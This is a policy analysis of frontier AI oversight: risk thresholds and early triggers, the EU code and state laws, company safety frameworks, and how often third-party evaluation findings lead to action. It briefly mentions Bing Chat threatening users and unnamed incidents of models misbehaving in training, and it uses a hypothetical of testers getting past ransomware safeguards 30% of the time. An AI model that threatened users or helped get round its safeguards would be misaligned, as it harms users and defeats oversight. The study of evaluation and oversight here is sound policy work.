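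An unselfish developer could still choose the right level, but the incentive is a strong reason to let someone else choose it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the best placed to set risk thresholds. But regulators have their own bias, because the public will blame an official for an attack that a ban could have prevented, but will seldom notice a medical discovery that a ban delayed. Publishing the assumed harm from each kind of error would let outsiders check for either bias.

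### Why triggers must be early

A government that waits for a model to reach the level of concern will respond too late, because the response takes time. If the response takes T months and the capability doubles every D months, the trigger must be at:

level of concern / 2^(T/D)

Suppose specialists become seriously worried when models can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and the government needs 12 months to respond. The estimates of doubling times described earlier would put the trigger at very different levels:

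| Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the level of concern | Trigger for an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1/2.8 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 1/5.9 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| 3.6 months | 1/10 | 48 minutes |

If evaluators test models only every six months, they may discover almost six months late that a model has crossed the trigger. Adding this delay gives a total of 18 months, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trigger falls to about 34 minutes. The formula works for quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons, but not for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%.

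An early trigger causes false alarms if progress slows. A government that set its trigger at 1 hour 22 minutes would expect models to take a year to reach eight hours. If the doubling time then lengthened to eight months, they would take about 20 months, and restrictions that began after 12 months would be premature. The early trigger should therefore start cheap preparations, such as drafting rules and hiring inspectors. A later trigger, closer to the level of concern, can impose the costly restrictions.

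Governments can also shorten the time they take to respond. If a law already authorised the regulator to act within three months, the trigger could be set at just over five hours instead of 1 hour 22 minutes. The government would then have better evidence when it acted, and less reason to fear a false alarm. A sudden jump like the one in April 2026 could still happen too fast for any trigger based on a trend, so some safeguards have to be ready before they seem necessary.

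### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a system of thresholds. It is one voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026, for example by recalling a model.

A developer that signs the code must define risk tiers before it assesses a model. CSET explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and that a developer should release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, adds that the developer must allow a safety margin for test errors and safeguards that may fail. The developer must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose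 AI code of practice* mentions that the code also covers early warning, through estimates of when models might exceed the highest tier.

The code lets each developer set the most important number, which is how much risk to accept. Fixing the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a release, but two companies can still choose very different standards.

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

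| Law | What developers must measure | What they must report | What they must act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by their own methods | A public safety framework, and critical incidents within 15 days | Their own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | A public safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic risks they identify |
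| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, largely as in California | Safety practices and significant incidents | The findings of yearly independent audits, from 2028 |

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses such risks before release, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The California Legislature also required large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline and its fines of up to $1 million for a first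 violation.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report, because it requires annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states does. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says gives developers time to prepare. By then, a capability that doubles every 4.7 months will have grown nearly sevenfold from its level in early December 2026. The Illinois Senate Republicans list fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

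None of these laws sets a common level of capability at which every developer must respond. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard that applies to all developers. This makes a vague framework legally safer than a precise one, since a company that promises to act when its model reaches a 10% success rate can visibly break its promise.

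*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, defends the law's approach as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. The report recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. It also urges the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

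Producing better evidence is a reasonable use of an early law, because it can improve many later decisions. But the evidence will be hard to compare if each company defines its own thresholds and tests. California could ask every company to report a few results under the same conditions, including the same token budget, without setting a common pass mark.

### How precise the companies' frameworks are

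The laws rely heavily on the companies' own frameworks, so it matters how much those frameworks commit the companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers numerical indicators and the safeguards paired with them. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would still reach only 39% in this area, compared with 75% on governance. Companies can therefore improve their governance largely by copying each other, but someone still has to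 work out how to express risk thresholds in numbers.

SaferAI helped develop the standard it used, and its scores required judgement. It scored only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less in practice than its framework commits it to. Still, the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check by reading the frameworks, and it matches the vague wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members.

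The frameworks also differ in what they measure. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for instance if good defences kept the harm low. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for cyber capabilities. In an earlier version, the company had said that the right threshold was not yet clear.

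### Making government tests mandatory

The US government tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic already had them. The Next Web notes that the office responsible has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. A developer could withdraw, and would have the most reason to do so when it expected a bad result.

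Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release, alongside the developers' own tests and independent assessments. It also proposes that legislators give governments the power in advance to respond in stages, from demanding more information, tests or safeguards to restricting access to computing power. AI systems that carry out AI research would face stricter limits as they became more autonomous.

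Granting authority in advance would let a government respond faster, and staging its powers would let it match the burden of its response to the strength of the evidence. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how legislators define "the most advanced models". But Microsoft's proposal would also bind the company if it built such a model, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

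A legal duty to test models can have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore be weaker if the agency lacked the staff to test models in time.

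Legislators could reverse that default and make developers wait until the test is finished. A shortage of inspectors would then delay useful models instead of letting untested ones through. Developers would lose money during the delay, so they would have a reason to support a larger budget for the agency. The delay might not be justified for a model that only slightly improves on one already tested. A short screening test could exempt such models if its threshold is low enough to catch a jump in capability.

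## Whether evaluation results change decisions

Even a mandatory test reduces a risk only if someone acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper et al., Belfer Center, November 2026) examines three and a half years of published evaluations to find out how often anyone acted on the results. It covers only third-party tests, meaning those by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

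### What companies did about 179 warnings

The team collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about leading models. It classed 211 of them as adverse, meaning that they came from test results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes it harder for companies to object that outsiders applied a standard the industry had never accepted.

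The team looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on who could use the model. The company also had to document the response publicly and say that the finding had prompted it.

| Finding or response | Number | Share |
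|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all 1,120 findings |
| Significant risks without a qualifying company response | 154 | 86% of 179 |
| Significant risks with one | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented use in policy | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 significant findings (86%) for which the study recorded no response. The study recorded no response if a developer quietly retrained its model after reading a report, or announced a safeguard without saying what had prompted it. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%, but the public record would look the same. Companies may keep a fix private because describing it can show attackers where the weakness was.

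Other features of the count could raise the figure. A company had only about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study appeared. Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes judgement, and Casper had already argued in early 2025 that governments should require outside assessments. But the team set its criteria for significant risk in advance, which limits how much its views could influence the result.

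The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety. In most cases, outsiders can't tell whether a warning led to any action. A hospital choosing an AI system or an insurer setting a premium therefore can't assume the developer has fixed a published problem.

Timing may also help explain why there has been only one binding action, since governments need longer than companies to respond and many of the findings are recent. Still, in the 39 other cases of policy use, officials noticed a finding without requiring anyone to act on it.

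The study doesn't cover developers' own tests, which are more common. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. A developer that finds a problem in an internal test can fix it before release without telling anyone.

Many other models have no published result to act on. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately.

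### Tests that led to action

Britain has a fairly clear route from measurement to advice. AISI tracks models' hacking ability to help governments prepare, and works with the NCSC, which publishes advice for businesses. When AISI reported in May 2026 that models had completed both of its simulated attacks, it also pointed readers to new NCSC advice on using AI to find security flaws. This works partly because the NCSC already has a duty to advise organisations and has staff who can turn a technical result into instructions. But businesses are free to ignore the advice, and AISI does not say which results led to which recommendations.

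Developers have sometimes restricted a model because of their own tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger protection, so it released the model with extra filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft.

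Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws 181 times. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, but did not offer the model to the public. In both cases, Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the response. Another company with the same results could have released either model without restrictions.

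Incidents can also change a company's plans. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This is evidence that companies will give up some speed for safety, but a good test should lead them to slow down before an incident happens.

The US government may be acting on tests more forcefully, though outsiders can hardly check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation states in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the commentator Gary Marcus describes a secret framework for deciding which models developers can release. After the organisation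 Protect Democracy sued to see it, the government handed over 132 pages of records, which Marcus says revealed the policy only "very partly".

Officials have good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, but not the criteria. A developer can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a release because of a dangerous test result or for political reasons. This concern is greater because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

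### What makes a result usable

Large developers have promised to let outside evaluators see more of their operations. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding such work. But access alone does not guarantee useful results, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

Suppose an evaluator hires people to try to get a model's help with ransomware, and they get past its safeguards in 30% of attempts. Whether this result changes any decision depends on who the evaluator is, what the developer let the evaluator see, when the evaluation finished and who has to respond.

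A reader first needs to know whether reporting bad news could hurt the evaluator financially. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluations by the developer, by contractors it hires and by independent third parties. A contractor who reports the 30% figure may not get the next contract. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside groups that help evaluate their models, and that most of the field's visible funding comes from a small set of sources. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California has begun to address such conflicts of interest with new laws on standards for evaluators and a public registry. A regulator could also choose the evaluator and bill the developer.

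Some critics think these reforms miss a deeper problem. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies, and that evaluators are less independent than they claim. The first objection holds where a model can go on sale unless someone proves it dangerous, but not where the developer must produce a satisfactory result before release. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies can also use favourable results to sell their products and argue against regulation.

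The evaluator's depth of access affects the number. If the evaluator can only chat with the model, the 30% may be too low, because an attacker who understands how the safeguards work could do better. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not enough time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

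Developers can also give evaluators less access than they promised. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the arrangement as meeting a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord.

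A result is most useful before release, when the developer can still change its plans easily. The AI Security Institute says it needs enough time to test a model rigorously, check the results and report back before the developer deploys it. If the developer learns of the 30% figure a week after launch, fixing the problem may mean taking features away from paying customers.

The result must also reach someone with the authority to act and a duty to respond. Even *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for clear accountability for decisions based on test results. Without it, the 30% figure might go to a research team with no say over the release, and the managers who make the decision might never have to explain why they went ahead.

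*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a fuller procedure. The company and a public oversight body would both receive the full findings. The company would document what it did in response and why, and the evaluator would retest the model, including for new problems caused by the fix.

The second test is important because a developer may fix only the examples in the report. In the ransomware case, it might block the particular phrases the attackers used. The old attempts could then succeed only 2% of the time, while reworded attempts still succeeded 28% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to try new attacks as well as the original ones.

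Contracts can keep even a sound result from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an exit clause lets a developer block publication of adverse findings, leaving only a statement that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but they hide the results that outsiders most need. METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval, although the report doesn't mark every place where METR left out supporting context.

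Publishing the company's response beside each finding would remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center study. Researchers could then tell whether the company had fixed, ignored or disputed each problem. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, checking and follow-up. These procedures would take developers time, so a regulator could reserve the full process for significant risks.

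### Whether regulation should wait for better measurement

A duty to respond makes sense only if the results are good enough to act on. Many people doubt that they are, and some therefore think governments should delay strict rules. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill that year partly because he wanted an approach based on empirical evidence.

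The case for waiting is strongest when a rule imposes large burdens and is hard to reverse. If a government bans the release of downloadable models above a certain size because it fears biological attacks, researchers and small companies immediately lose useful tools. If trials later show that the models add almost nothing to what people can find online, the ban will have done harm for little benefit. Advocates of evidence-based policy therefore want research on marginal risk to guide such decisions.

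Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the opposing argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that demanding more of it can become an excuse for delay. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. In both debates, industries had a financial interest in making the science look unsettled.

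The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse calls for evidence, but not that they always do. By 1965, researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas the evidence for some AI risks, such as a lone attacker causing an epidemic, is thin.

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that the available evidence is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also easier to study than others, and a good record can hide a rare danger. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. A government that waits for evidence under these conditions will respond to risks that are easy to document and may neglect worse ones.

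One proposal distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information.

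Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments, monitoring models after release, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea had partial requirements. The United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures, a government AI institute. Some American states have since added incident-reporting requirements, and Illinois has also added an audit requirement.

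Documentation is central to the list because companies otherwise have a reason not to write down what they know. An engineer's email about a danger can help an opponent win a lawsuit, so lawyers advise staff to be careful what they put in writing. A legal duty to record risks removes much of the advantage of staying ignorant. The records also let a court or regulator compare developers' precautions.

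Process rules also burden developers. Casper and colleagues call the downside of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is fair for a registration form but less convincing for an independent assessment that includes a laboratory trial as expensive as the one in Cambridge. They respond that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That response applies less to smaller companies, so the requirements should depend on how dangerous a model might plausibly be.

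Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The reply is sound as long as officials use the information to drop unnecessary rules too.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the next step than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. Advocates of evidence-based policy have since become more specific, asking governments to encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also acknowledge that the tobacco industry exploited scientific uncertainty. The remaining dispute is mainly about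 how much evidence should precede a costly restriction.

Governments can start some of this work without new legislation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already gives agencies a mandate to evaluate AI systems continuously. For example, an agency that buys an AI system could make regular testing a condition of the contract. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a cycle in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls.

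Producing more evidence will not be enough if nobody has to respond to it. A rule meant to produce evidence should therefore require a company to disclose significant findings and respond to them. The company could respond that a finding is wrong, as long as it gives its reasons and the evaluator can check them.

Anyone who wants to postpone a stricter rule can say what evidence would justify the rule, who will collect that evidence, and by when. This would help distinguish a serious request for research from an attempt to delay. The deadline needs to be short when a capability is improving as quickly as hacking. A legislature could pass the rule now and have it take effect only if the research finds the danger.
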